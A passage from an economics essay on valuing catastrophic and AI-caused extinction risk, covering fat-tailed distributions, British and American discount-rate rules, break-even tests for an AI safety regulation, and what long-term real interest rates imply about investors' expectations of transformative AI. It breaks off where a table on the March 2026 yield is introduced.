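The first condition is a fat tail, which means that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares two distributions for global warming that both give about a one-in-ten chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of 20°C or more is 0.0045 percent under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7 percent under the fat-tailed one, nearly 400 times as high. We can't tell from data which distribution is right, because nobody has observed such warming.

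Weitzman argues that not knowing how widely outcomes vary produces fat tails. Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Anyone who estimates the width from limited data must allow for the chance that it is much larger than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. The tails get thinner with more data but remain fat for any finite number of observations.

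The second condition concerns the value of consumption to people who have almost none. With γ above zero, the standard utility function implies that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In Weitzman's analysis, worse disasters are less likely, but the value of an extra dollar to the survivors rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of one guaranteed dollar in the future is infinite. Taken literally, this implies that society should give up nearly all its income to provide that dollar, or to prevent the disaster.

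Weitzman treats the infinity as a sign that the tail can determine the result of the whole analysis, however carefully economists have estimated the likelier outcomes. He does not take the infinity literally.

### Limits on the loss

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the conditions are too special to overturn cost-benefit analysis in general. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that would destroy all consumption unless society spent $10 trillion to deflect it. The standard utility function implies that society should pay this even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^20, or far smaller. No society behaves that way, so the loss from zero consumption must be finite.

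He also estimated how fat the tail of economic disasters has been. Among 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output per person fell by more than half in 1.1 percent of the ten-year periods. Larger falls were rare enough that, by his calculation, the theorem would require a γ of about 4 or more, which is higher than economists usually find. Using only the worst disasters, he found a fatter tail and a threshold of about 3.4. This is useful evidence about wars and slumps in single countries, but weaker evidence about a global catastrophe, because the rest of the world could still trade with the affected countries and send them aid.

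Nordhaus also argues that an infinite expected loss does not justify spending on measures that have no effect, a point that applies directly to AI. If nothing could stop an asteroid, the risk of an impact would be irrelevant to policy, however terrible the impact would be. Willingness to pay for a measure has to depend on what the measure achieves, and the theorem does not model the effect of any policy.

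Pindyck proposes capping the value of an extra dollar at the value of a life, or at some multiple of it to allow for lost future generations. Any cap makes the expected loss finite, but Weitzman argues in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the problem remains, because the result then depends on where the cap is set.

Applying Weitzman's caps to Pindyck's example supports both Weitzman and Pindyck. The table shows the expected value of an extra dollar, relative to its value today, when γ is 2. The first column gives the fall in consumption at which the cap applies. A fall of 99 percent corresponds to a life worth about 100 years of consumption, and a fall of 99.9 percent to one worth about 1,000.

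| Fall in consumption at which the cap applies | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No cap | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low cap, the thin tail gives the higher value, as Pindyck says can happen, because it makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. With a higher cap, the fat tail gives the higher value, and making life ten times as valuable raises the result almost fivefold. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011) finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. One practical test, based on the table, is to change the cap and see whether the advice changes.

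The infinity in Weitzman's argument is less of a problem for human extinction. It arises because an extra dollar would be limitlessly valuable to survivors with almost nothing, whereas after extinction it is worth nothing to anyone. Jones's model has a single disaster with a fixed loss, so uncertainty about its probability does not produce an infinite value. A planner who thinks risks of 1 and 10 percent are equally likely can use the average, 5.5 percent. Weitzman's worry about the cap still applies, because the cap here is the value placed on survival. In the corrected version of Jones's model, including one future generation raised optimal spending from zero to 4.9 percent of GDP.

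### Several catastrophes at once

Efforts to reduce the danger from AI compete for money with efforts to reduce other dangers. Governments normally assess each project separately and approve those whose benefits exceed their costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this rule fails when the projects are large enough to change how rich society is.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Consumption is 1 today. At the future date it will be 1 if society averts both, 0.5 if it averts one and 0.25 if it averts neither. Averting a catastrophe costs a fixed share of consumption, both today and at the future date. There is no discounting, and γ is 2.

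If there were only one catastrophe, society would pay up to 33 percent of consumption to avert it. If there were a second one too, society would pay 40 percent to avert the first, because people would be poorer in the future and each dollar saved would matter more. This increase requires γ to be above 1. But society would pay only 60 percent to avert both, less than twice 40 percent, because giving up consumption to avert one makes it more painful to give up more for the other.

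Now suppose that averting each one costs 35 percent. Assessed separately, both projects pass, since 40 is more than 35. Welfare tells a different story:

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption at the future date | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.33 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to avert one and accept the other. After paying to avert the first, society would give up only 33 percent of what remains to avert the second. Dealing with the worst catastrophe first is not always right either. Martin and Pindyck give an example of three catastrophes where averting the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, but the best policy is to avert the other two and accept the first.

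How much this matters for AI depends on the size of the budget. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.14 percent of GDP a year, too little to affect the value of a dollar, so assessing each program separately works well enough. It would not at 15.8 percent of GDP, because with γ at 2, a dollar is worth 41 percent more to people who have already given up that share of their consumption. A pandemic program that passed a cost-benefit test before might then fail it.

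The effect of background risk also depends on whether the other dangers are lethal. In Martin and Pindyck's example, the second catastrophe makes people poorer, which raises the value of averting the first. If the second would kill everyone, it lowers that value, because people saved from the first might die in the second. Jones accounts for other extinction risks this way, through the discount factor β. If they had a 10 percent chance of ending humanity in the same decade, removing the risk from AI would be worth 10 percent less. Jones expects the real adjustment to be small, because he thinks the other risks are small.

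## How government appraisal rules treat catastrophic risk

Jones uses a discount factor to account for other extinction risks, and the British government has long done something similar when it appraises projects such as railways and hospitals. Its finance ministry, HM Treasury, publishes a manual for weighing costs against benefits. According to the manual's official web page, *The Green Book* (2013), departments must follow the manual when they propose significant public spending and should also use it to assess regulations. The American equivalent for regulations is Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes for federal agencies.

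### The Green Book's 1 percent

Under the rules of February 2026, British civil servants discounted costs and benefits in the first 30 years by 3.5 percent a year after inflation. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) builds the rate from four numbers:

Discount rate = impatience + catastrophic risk + γ × growth of consumption per person

3.5% = 0.5% + 1.0% + 1.0 × 2.0%

Impatience is the preference for benefits now rather than later. The last term reflects the lower value of an extra pound to people who will be richer. The 1 percent for catastrophic risk, written L, covers "unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal", such as a natural disaster unconnected with the project. L also includes a small premium because most projects pay off best when incomes are already high. HM Treasury cites studies or data for the other three numbers but none for L.

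The 1 percent allowance for catastrophic risk reduces the present value of a benefit 50 years away by 39 percent, as a hazard of 1 percent a year would. At the full discount rate, £1 million in 50 years is worth £197,000 today. Without the allowance, it would be worth about £320,000.

The allowance for catastrophe matters even more for policies that save lives, where it makes up two thirds of the discount rate. The Treasury discounts health benefits by only 1.5 percent a year, because an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer.

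Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, find that the 1 percent allowance mixes existential risk with individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". Nobody can therefore work out how much of it stands for human extinction, let alone extinction caused by AI. If all of it did, it would imply a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century, a prediction the Treasury does not make.

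### The Stern Review's 0.1 percent

In the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), written for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used a much smaller number, 0.1 percent a year, to account for the chance that future people will never exist. He argued that their well-being matters as much as ours and that this chance is the only good reason to discount it.

| Years ahead | Value left after a 1% yearly allowance | Value left after a 0.1% yearly allowance |
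|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 14% | 82% |

Stern's 0.1 percent a year implies an almost 10 percent chance of extinction per century from all causes. That annual rate is close to the 0.07 percent implied by the LEAP experts' forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and both are far below the Treasury's 1 percent.

Stern's overall discount rate was 1.4 percent, based on growth of 1.3 percent a year and γ at 1. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) describes this as much lower than the rates in traditional climate models. Nordhaus complained that Stern's radical conclusions came from "an extreme assumption about discounting". Climate damage of £1 million in 100 years' time is worth about £249,000 today at Stern's rate, but £51,000 under the February 2026 rules.

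The Treasury adopted part of Stern's argument. When a project's effects last more than 50 years, Treasury analysts repeat the calculation with the discount for impatience set to zero. They keep the allowance for catastrophe in this second calculation, and it starts at ten times Stern's.

Any fixed yearly risk becomes implausible over very long periods. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Suppose instead that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.2 percent or zero. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about one in two. Uncertainty about the yearly risk is therefore a reason to lower the discount rate for the distant future.

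### The British review of 2026

In their review, finished in June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended keeping L at 1 percent but redefining it as a risk premium. The premium would be added because an ordinary project such as a road brings its largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least. Disasters would enter the formula separately, as a deduction of 0.5 percentage points.

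Catastrophic risk can raise or lower the value of a future pound, depending on whether people survive. Freeman and Groom set γ at 1.25, so an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much to someone whose income has halved. A 2 percent chance that everyone's income halves therefore raises the expected value of a guaranteed future pound by almost 3 percent. A 2 percent chance of extinction lowers it by 2 percent, because nobody would be left to spend the pound. A government should therefore save more for the future if it expects a disaster to leave people poorer, and less if it expects extinction. The old allowance treated every catastrophe like extinction. The new formula has a term for disasters that leave people poorer, but no separate term for extinction.

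Freeman and Groom also proposed a lower discount rate for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that bring most of their benefits in a disaster. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. For such projects, L would be −0.5 percent, and the discount rate for the first 30 years would be 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent.

| Rates | £1 million of benefits in 50 years | A life saved in 50 years, compared with one saved now |
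|---|---|---|
| February 2026 rules | £197,000 | 0.50 |
| Recommended standard rates | £251,000 | 0.68 |
| Recommended social insurance rates | £524,000 | 1.41 |

The last column assumes that the monetary value of health grows by 2 percent a year, which Freeman and Groom think could be an acceptable default. At the social insurance rate, that growth outpaces the discounting, so a life saved in 50 years counts for more than one saved today.

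Preparing for an AI disaster that would leave most people alive but much poorer seems to fit the definition of social insurance. The argument is weaker for preventing extinction, because the benefits would go to people in a surviving world that might be very rich.

The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers cut the headline rate to 3 percent and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The table's last two rows show what Freeman and Groom proposed, which may differ in places from the new Treasury rules.

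For the largest and most complex projects, Freeman and Groom want analysts to calculate the effects on welfare directly instead of using a standard discount rate, partly because such projects "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself". A rule that substantially changed the development of AI would belong in this group. The growth models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner are early attempts to calculate welfare effects directly.

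### When the policy changes the risk

Like any fixed hazard in a discount rate, the Treasury's allowance for catastrophic risk lowers the value placed on a safety policy's future benefits. It also leaves out the policy's improvement to the odds of survival, unless analysts count that as a benefit.

An analyst who holds the discount rate fixed would record no gain from lowering the risk of extinction. Suppose well-being stays at today's level for as long as humanity survives, and people discount the future by 0.5 percent a year out of impatience. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, the whole future is worth 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 66.7 years of today's well-being. A policy that permanently lowered the risk to 0.9 percent would raise this to about 71.4 years, a gain of nearly five years of everyone's well-being.

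| Yearly extinction risk | Value of the future, in years of today's well-being | Gain from removing a tenth of the risk | Gain from removing 0.01 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 167 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 67 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 40 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

As the level of risk rises, safety work that removes a fixed share of it is at first worth more, but work that removes a fixed amount is worth less because people saved from one disaster are more likely to die in the next.

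The Treasury defines the allowance as covering risks that an appraisal does not normally include. An appraisal of AI safety is about the danger from AI, so analysts should take that danger out of the discount rate and count its reduction as a benefit. They could not remove it accurately from the old allowance, because nobody knows how much of the 1 percent was for AI. Counting the benefit is more important, and it requires only an estimate of how much the policy lowers the risk.

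### Circular A-4

OMB's Circular A-4, issued in 2003, told agencies to calculate results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. It based these rates on market returns, with no explicit allowance for catastrophe. A benefit of $1 million in 50 years is worth $228,000 today at 3 percent and $34,000 at 7 percent.

In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget issued a new version of the circular. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the draft, thinks that research on regulation had advanced enough by then to justify a substantial update. The new version set a default discount rate of 2 percent and dropped the 7 percent rate, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. At 2 percent, the same $1 million is worth $372,000. For effects in the 2160s and beyond, the rate fell to 1.1 percent.

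A summary on the American Economic Association's website gives the two usual defenses of the 7 percent rate. The rate was supposed to reflect lost private investment and the risk that benefits shrink when the economy does badly. The second defense makes sense for a bridge that people use less in a recession. But it has the same fault as the British allowance when applied to a safety measure, because it marks a policy down for producing its benefits in a disaster.

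The 2023 version also differed in whose lives it counted. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that OMB kept its recommendation to take a global point of view. For a danger that threatens everyone, this could multiply the number of lives counted by about 25.

These changes did not last. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the one from 2003.

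### Catastrophe among the costs and benefits

Appraisers can also count a catastrophe directly, as one of the outcomes that a policy makes more or less likely. Whether they do so depends partly on which central estimate they use. In the February version of HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the central estimate is the most likely value, with a range of values that might reasonably occur around it. Extinction with a 2 percent probability is never the most likely outcome, so such an estimate leaves it out, just as the median growth forecast does. The manual permits analysts to use the probability-weighted average instead, which would include it.

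The Treasury asks analysts to consider "tail risks", which are rare outcomes with extreme costs, such as a pandemic. It warns that confidence intervals and estimates of the level that costs should exceed only one time in ten often fail to capture these risks. But it asks only that analysts consider them "proportionately", so analysts must judge how much effort to put in.

When analysts cannot value a benefit in money, they may describe it in words. HM Treasury gives national security as an example and says that a project may be worthwhile even if its measured benefits are smaller than its costs. A catastrophe can therefore influence a decision without a monetary value, but a minister cannot tell from a description whether the risk justifies spending £10 million or £10 billion.

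### Break-even analysis

In the 2003 circular, OMB tells agencies that cannot quantify an important benefit to use break-even analysis, which means working out how small the benefit could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. The British government's equivalent is the switching value, the value of an uncertain number at which the advice would change.

Suppose, for illustration, that a US rule on AI safety costs developers $1 billion a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the total is $8.5 billion in today's money. If AI killed all 330 million Americans, the loss would be $4.7 quadrillion at the transportation department's value of $14.2 million per life. If that happened in ten years, the loss would be $3.5 quadrillion in today's money. Dividing the cost by this discounted loss shows that the rule would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 410,000.

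| Discount rate | Break-even reduction if the danger comes in 10 years | Break-even reduction if it comes in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (2023 circular) | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 190,000 |
| 3% (2003 circular) | 1 in 410,000 | 1 in 125,000 |
| 7% (2003 circular) | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 23,000 |

The long dispute over discount rates hardly matters for a danger ten years away, but for one 50 years away, raising the rate from 2 to 7 percent makes the test more than eight times as hard to pass. For a disaster that killed a tenth of Americans, the rule would need to lower the probability ten times as much, or by 1 in 41,000 with a 3 percent discount rate and a danger ten years away.

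The calculation avoids one weakness of the larger estimates, because a change in risk of about two in a million per person is well within the range the value of a statistical life was meant for. But like Jones's models, it counts extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

If Jones's baseline risk of 1 percent over ten years is right, the rule would have to remove only about one part in 4,000 of that risk to break even. Nobody could measure so small an effect. The Treasury wants analysts to judge from past evidence whether a break-even value is likely, but there is no past evidence about AI catastrophes. A rule might also increase the risk, for example by moving development to countries with weaker safeguards. Adding a 1 in 410,000 chance of catastrophe would do as much harm as the rule's entire cost. The dispute over a cheap rule should therefore be about whether it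 makes people safer at all, since almost any improvement would justify its cost.

More expensive rules must reduce risk by more to justify their cost. A rule that reduced US output by 1 percent for ten years, or about $280 billion a year, would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.07 percentage points. That is 7 percent of Jones's baseline risk, and a weak rule could easily fall short. In Britain, the Treasury tells analysts to ignore effects on GDP when they compare options, because most proposals are too small to affect the economy perceptibly. An appraisal of a far-reaching AI rule that followed this instruction could leave out the rule's largest cost as well as its largest benefit.

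## What long-term interest rates should show

Officials choose the discount rates in government manuals, but lenders and borrowers set market interest rates with their own money at stake. Someone who expects humanity to die out soon has little reason to lend for 30 years. Long-term interest rates might therefore show how seriously investors take the danger from AI. The relevant figure is the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. The yield on inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, measures it directly.

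### The saver's choice

Suppose a person gives up a dollar of consumption today and lends it for a year at a real interest rate of r. The cost is u′(c₀), the value of one more dollar at today's level of consumption. Next year the person gets back 1 + r dollars, each worth u′(c₁). That value shrinks by a factor of e^(−ρ) for impatience and e^(−δ) for the chance that nobody survives to spend the money. If lending were worth more than it cost, people would lend more, and the rate would fall until the two sides were equal:

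u′(c₀) = e^(−ρ) × e^(−δ) × E[u′(c₁)] × (1 + r)

E stands for the average over all outcomes in which humanity survives. In the standard utility function, u′(c) equals c^(−γ). If growth follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation s, the interest rate is approximately

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²s²

The first three terms have the same form as the British Treasury's discount rate. Lenders want compensation for waiting (ρ), for the chance that nobody survives to be repaid (δ), and for giving up money now when they expect to be richer later (γg). If that chance of extinction is 2 percent a year, it adds 2 percentage points to the interest rate. The last term lowers the rate, because people who are unsure how much they will have later save more as a precaution.

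The last term is tiny for ordinary yearly fluctuations in growth. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a year, it lowers the rate by 0.08 points. But if people do not know the long-run growth rate itself, the error compounds every year, so the term lowers the rate more for longer loans. A standard deviation of 2.5 points in the long-run growth rate lowers a 30-year rate by 0.9 points with γ at 1 and by 3.8 points with γ at 2.

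The table leaves out uncertainty and sets impatience at 1 percent a year.

| Real interest rate | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 3% | 5% |
| 2% growth, 2% yearly extinction hazard | 5% | 7% |
| 10% growth, no extinction risk | 11% | 21% |
| 10% growth, 2% yearly extinction hazard | 13% | 23% |

Growth of 10 percent raises the interest rate by 8 or 16 points, depending on γ, while the extinction hazard adds 2 points in every case. An increase in expected growth from 2 percent to 4 percent if γ is 1, or to 3 percent if γ is 2, would have the same effect as the hazard. Most of the forecasts of catastrophe imply a hazard much smaller than 2 percent a year. The LEAP experts' 0.08 percent a year would add only 0.08 points.

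### Why abundance and extinction look alike

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that advanced AI should raise long-term real interest rates whether it makes people rich or kills them. They developed the argument later that year in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish 2023).

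Their post also estimates how large the effect should be. They used the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's yearly probabilities of transformative AI, which start at 2 percent, rise to 4 percent, and imply about a 63 percent chance by 2052. They assumed AI would cause extinction in 15 percent of cases and growth of 30 percent a year in the rest. With γ at 1, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI never arrives.

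The predicted rate hardly depends on whether the AI is dangerous. It would be 5.8 percent if the AI were certain to be safe and 6.3 percent if it were certain to kill everyone. The two rates are close because a bond's payout would be worth almost as little to people who had become very rich as it would be after extinction. If growth of 30 percent a year began halfway through the life of a 30-year bond, consumption would be more than 50 times today's level when the bond paid out, and with γ at 1 a dollar would be worth less than 2 percent of its value today.

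Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, express this through the stochastic discount factor, the weight that investors place today on one unit of consumption in a particular future state. The price of a safe bond is the average of this factor over all future states. The factor is zero if everyone is dead or if people live in a post-scarcity economy where they can already have anything they want. Bond prices therefore reveal at most the combined probability of these two outcomes.

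### The evidence from past growth and mortality

Chow and colleagues tested whether expected growth raises real rates, using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters, with data from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the measure, and by about half a point on average. Earlier studies had often found a weak or negative relationship. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the paper again finds a positive link between real rates and both the growth forecasters expected and the growth that followed.

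This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but changes in growth forecasts explain only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in changes in real interest rates. The forecasts were also for ordinary economies, so the results may not hold for growth of 10 or 30 percent.

The evidence about extinction is much thinner. Nobody can measure how the risk of extinction has changed over time, so Chow and colleagues rely on evidence from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

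These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they do not show what happens to interest rates when everyone faces the same danger. Cold War surveys about nuclear war come closer, but Chow and his coauthors summarize them inconsistently. The 2023 post says people who feared nuclear war more saved less, whereas the paper says several of the studies found the opposite. Many people also expected to survive a nuclear war, which gave them a reason to save that they would not have had if they expected extinction.

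### What low rates ruled out

At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent. A year earlier, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4 percent, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss after inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit.

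The inference is strongest against very short timelines. In their model, a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2032 would raise 30-year rates by 6.5 points, but real rates in their data had never exceeded 5 percent. A 20 percent chance by 2043 would add only 1.1 points, and a 10 percent chance would add half a point. Even in 2022, no one could have ruled out those lower probabilities with a model that overestimated the normal rate by more than a point.

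### Real yields in 2026

Real rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He considered this within the historical range and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations common in San Francisco. He thought markets still ruled out growth above 10 percent in the near future, but acknowledged that an expectation of 5 percent growth would be hard to detect.

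Suppose, however, that AI caused the entire increase of 1.15 percentage points since the end of 2022. That is about what the model in the 2023 post predicts for a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. The implied probability of extinction then ranges from zero, if such AI is certain to be safe, to about 20 percent, if it is certain to be deadly. It is 3 percent under the post's assumption that transformative AI leads to extinction in 15 percent of cases.

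Other causes could account for some or all of the increase. Halperin attributes most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He says heavy borrowing by technology companies to build data centers is probably raising rates too. That borrowing is a consequence of AI, but it would raise rates even if bondholders expected neither abundance nor extinction.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, try to separate the causes of the rise in the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. They estimate it from bond prices as the average real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, after removing the extra return they demand for holding long-term bonds. Four such estimates rose by about a percentage point from their lows in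 2020 or 2021 to 2025.

News about government deficits explains about a fifth of the increase. News from the Federal Reserve explains none of it, and neither does AI news, since the estimates fell in the days around major model releases. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle, particularly because aging populations and other long-term trends still seem to be holding rates down. If those trends are offsetting part of an increase caused by AI, AI's effect could be larger than the observed rise.

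Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the natural rate of interest. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects higher productivity to raise it and has modestly increased his estimate for that reason. Kevin Warsh, the chair, argues that AI will hold down costs and inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch take this to imply a lower natural rate.

### Betting on extinction

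Rates reflect what informed investors believe only if those investors can profit from being right. An investor who thinks rates are too low can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back at a lower price once rates have risen. If a bond fund's price falls by about 20 percent for each percentage point that rates rise, a 3-point rise would cut its price by about 60 percent. Chow and colleagues estimate that if investors are underestimating AI this badly, at least $1 trillion is at stake in US government bonds alone.

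A trader cannot collect on a bet after extinction, but Chow and his coauthors reply that the bet pays off earlier, as soon as other investors become worried and rates rise. It fails only if catastrophe comes too suddenly for those investors to react. But a trader who expects some warning also has to judge how long it will last, because a fortune won a week before extinction is worth very little.

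The bet can also pay off for reasons unrelated to AI. The rise in 30-year real yields between the end of 2022 and March 2026 would have lowered the price of such a fund by about 23 percent, before interest, whether or not AI caused the rise. A trader who is right about AI can also lose money for years if a recession or a change in monetary policy pushes rates down.

Borrowing money and spending it avoids the problem of collecting. In an example from the 2023 post, a person expects a 50 percent chance of extinction next year and can borrow at zero interest. If they borrow $10, they will repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50 percent chance that nobody will be alive to repay it. The person should keep borrowing until the rate reaches 100 percent. Chow and his coauthors suggest that people who believe in short timelines could use such loans to pay for AI safety research.

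Few people can borrow on those terms. Lenders look at income and collateral, and they charge households more than they charge the US government. If a bank charges 2 percentage points more, someone who puts the yearly hazard at 2 percent gains nothing from taking the loan. The borrower also has a 98 percent chance of surviving the year and having to repay it. But people with savings can sell their bonds and spend the money instead of borrowing. If enough large bondholders did so, rates would rise.

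Perhaps few investors think about extinction. Chow and his coauthors answer that prices can be accurate even when most people pay no attention, as long as some well-funded investors do. They cite the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, after which stock traders seem to have identified the company responsible before investigators published anything. But engineers knew things about the shuttle that others could learn, and an official inquiry soon showed who was right. Nobody has comparable knowledge about extinction, and the question would not be settled in time for traders to profit.

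### Disasters that people survive

The prospect of a catastrophe that leaves survivors has the opposite effect on interest rates. It makes a guaranteed future payment worth more, as in Freeman and Groom's review of British discount rates, so demand for safe bonds rises. This raises bond prices and lowers rates.

If each year brings a 2 percent chance that everyone's consumption halves, the risk lowers the real rate by almost 6 points when γ is 2, because a dollar would be worth four times as much after the halving. When γ is 1, the risk lowers the rate by about 2 points. A 2 percent annual chance of extinction raises the rate by 2 points at either value of γ.

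The two effects can cancel out. With γ at 2, a 1.5 percent yearly chance of extinction and a 0.5 percent yearly chance of halved consumption leave the interest rate where it would be with no danger. An investor who watched only the rate would miss a 2 percent yearly risk of catastrophe. This assumes the government still pays its debts after the disaster. If it might default, bonds would offer less protection, and the risk of halved consumption would lower the rate by less.

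*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents under Chen's direction, describes a disaster in which an AI singularity takes consumption away from today's investors, although they survive and the economy does not shrink. Most of them cannot buy shares in the private companies that would gain, so they pay a premium for publicly traded AI stocks as insurance. Andrews and Farboodi point out that fear of this kind of disaster might also raise bond prices, which would lower yields.

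Share prices could in principle help to distinguish the risk of extinction from the risk of a disaster that people survive. Chow and colleagues note that extinction would wipe out shares and bonds alike, so it gives investors no reason to prefer one to the other, whereas a survivable disaster usually hurts shares more. But expected profits from AI also affect share prices, and in Chen's model AI stocks serve as insurance against disaster.

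### When growth does not raise rates

The link between growth and interest rates depends on extra money becoming less valuable as people grow richer. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of the same goods makes each extra dollar less useful, but new products could keep extra dollars valuable, much as Trammell argued that new products could raise the ceiling on utility in Jones's models. People would then have good reason to save for the future, so rates need not rise.

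One reply in the discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* is that new goods have historically slowed the fall in the value of extra money but have not stopped it. If so, low rates are still evidence that most investors do not expect transformative AI soon, but weaker evidence than the basic equation implies. The objection that new goods keep money valuable applies only to the effect of growth on rates. Expecting extinction would raise rates with or without new goods, so if new goods did keep money valuable, a rise in rates would be a clearer sign of extinction risk.

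Interest rates also depend heavily on who receives the gains from AI, as two models by the economist Caleb Maresca show. The first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that AI will replace all human workers and that their wages will go to the people who control the AI. The more capital a household owns when the AI arrives, the larger its share of the AI labor, so households compete to acquire capital beforehand. Anyone who lends money instead gives up part of that future share, and therefore demands a high interest rate.

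The table shows rates in the first year, using Cotra's forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive and those of the forecasting platform Metaculus.

| Real interest rate in Maresca's first model | Wealth does not affect shares of AI labor | Shares are proportional to wealth |
|---|---|---|
| One-year, Cotra's timeline | 3.05% | 9.85% |
| One-year, Metaculus timeline | 3.07% | 16.34% |
| 30-year, Cotra's timeline | 7.21% | 12.22% |
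| 30-year, Metaculus timeline | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Households in this model initially save about 80 percent of their income, which Maresca admits is extreme. Because they all start with the same wealth and save equally, none ends up with a larger share, and all would be better off if they agreed to save less. The high interest rates also depend on the assumption that capital gives its owner a claim on AI labor but bonds do not. If bonds did too, lenders would no longer need extra compensation, and the interest rate would follow the return on capital, which falls as households save more.

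Maresca's second model gives the opposite result. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares, rises from 6 to more than 20 percent.

Andrews and Farboodi's explanation is that AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds own few shares and may lose wages, so their consumption can fall while the economy grows quickly. The growth rate in the interest-rate equation is the growth rate of these people's consumption, so with impatience of 1 percent and γ at 2, an expected fall of half a percent a year would bring the interest rate to zero.

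Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that wealthy investors have the most influence on asset prices, so even if only a few people became very rich, their wish to spend more now would push rates up. This reply works if those people trade safe bonds as readily as they trade shares, which they do not in Maresca's second model. Neither of Maresca's models includes extinction. Adding an extinction hazard to the basic equation would raise the interest rate by the size of the hazard, but an observer who did not know which model was right could not separate the hazard's effect from the effects of unequal growth.

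Even without inequality, fast growth can leave interest rates almost unchanged if it is risky. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (2026), Wachter and Wachter infer from AI investment that long-term growth will average about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. In their model, this raises the safe rate by only about half a percentage point, because precautionary saving offsets most of the effect of faster growth.

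### Whether a rate can identify a probability

The interest-rate equation has one observed number and at least five unknown ones. The table shows four sets of assumptions, each with impatience at 1 percent, that all produce the March 2026 30-year real yield of 2.75 percent.

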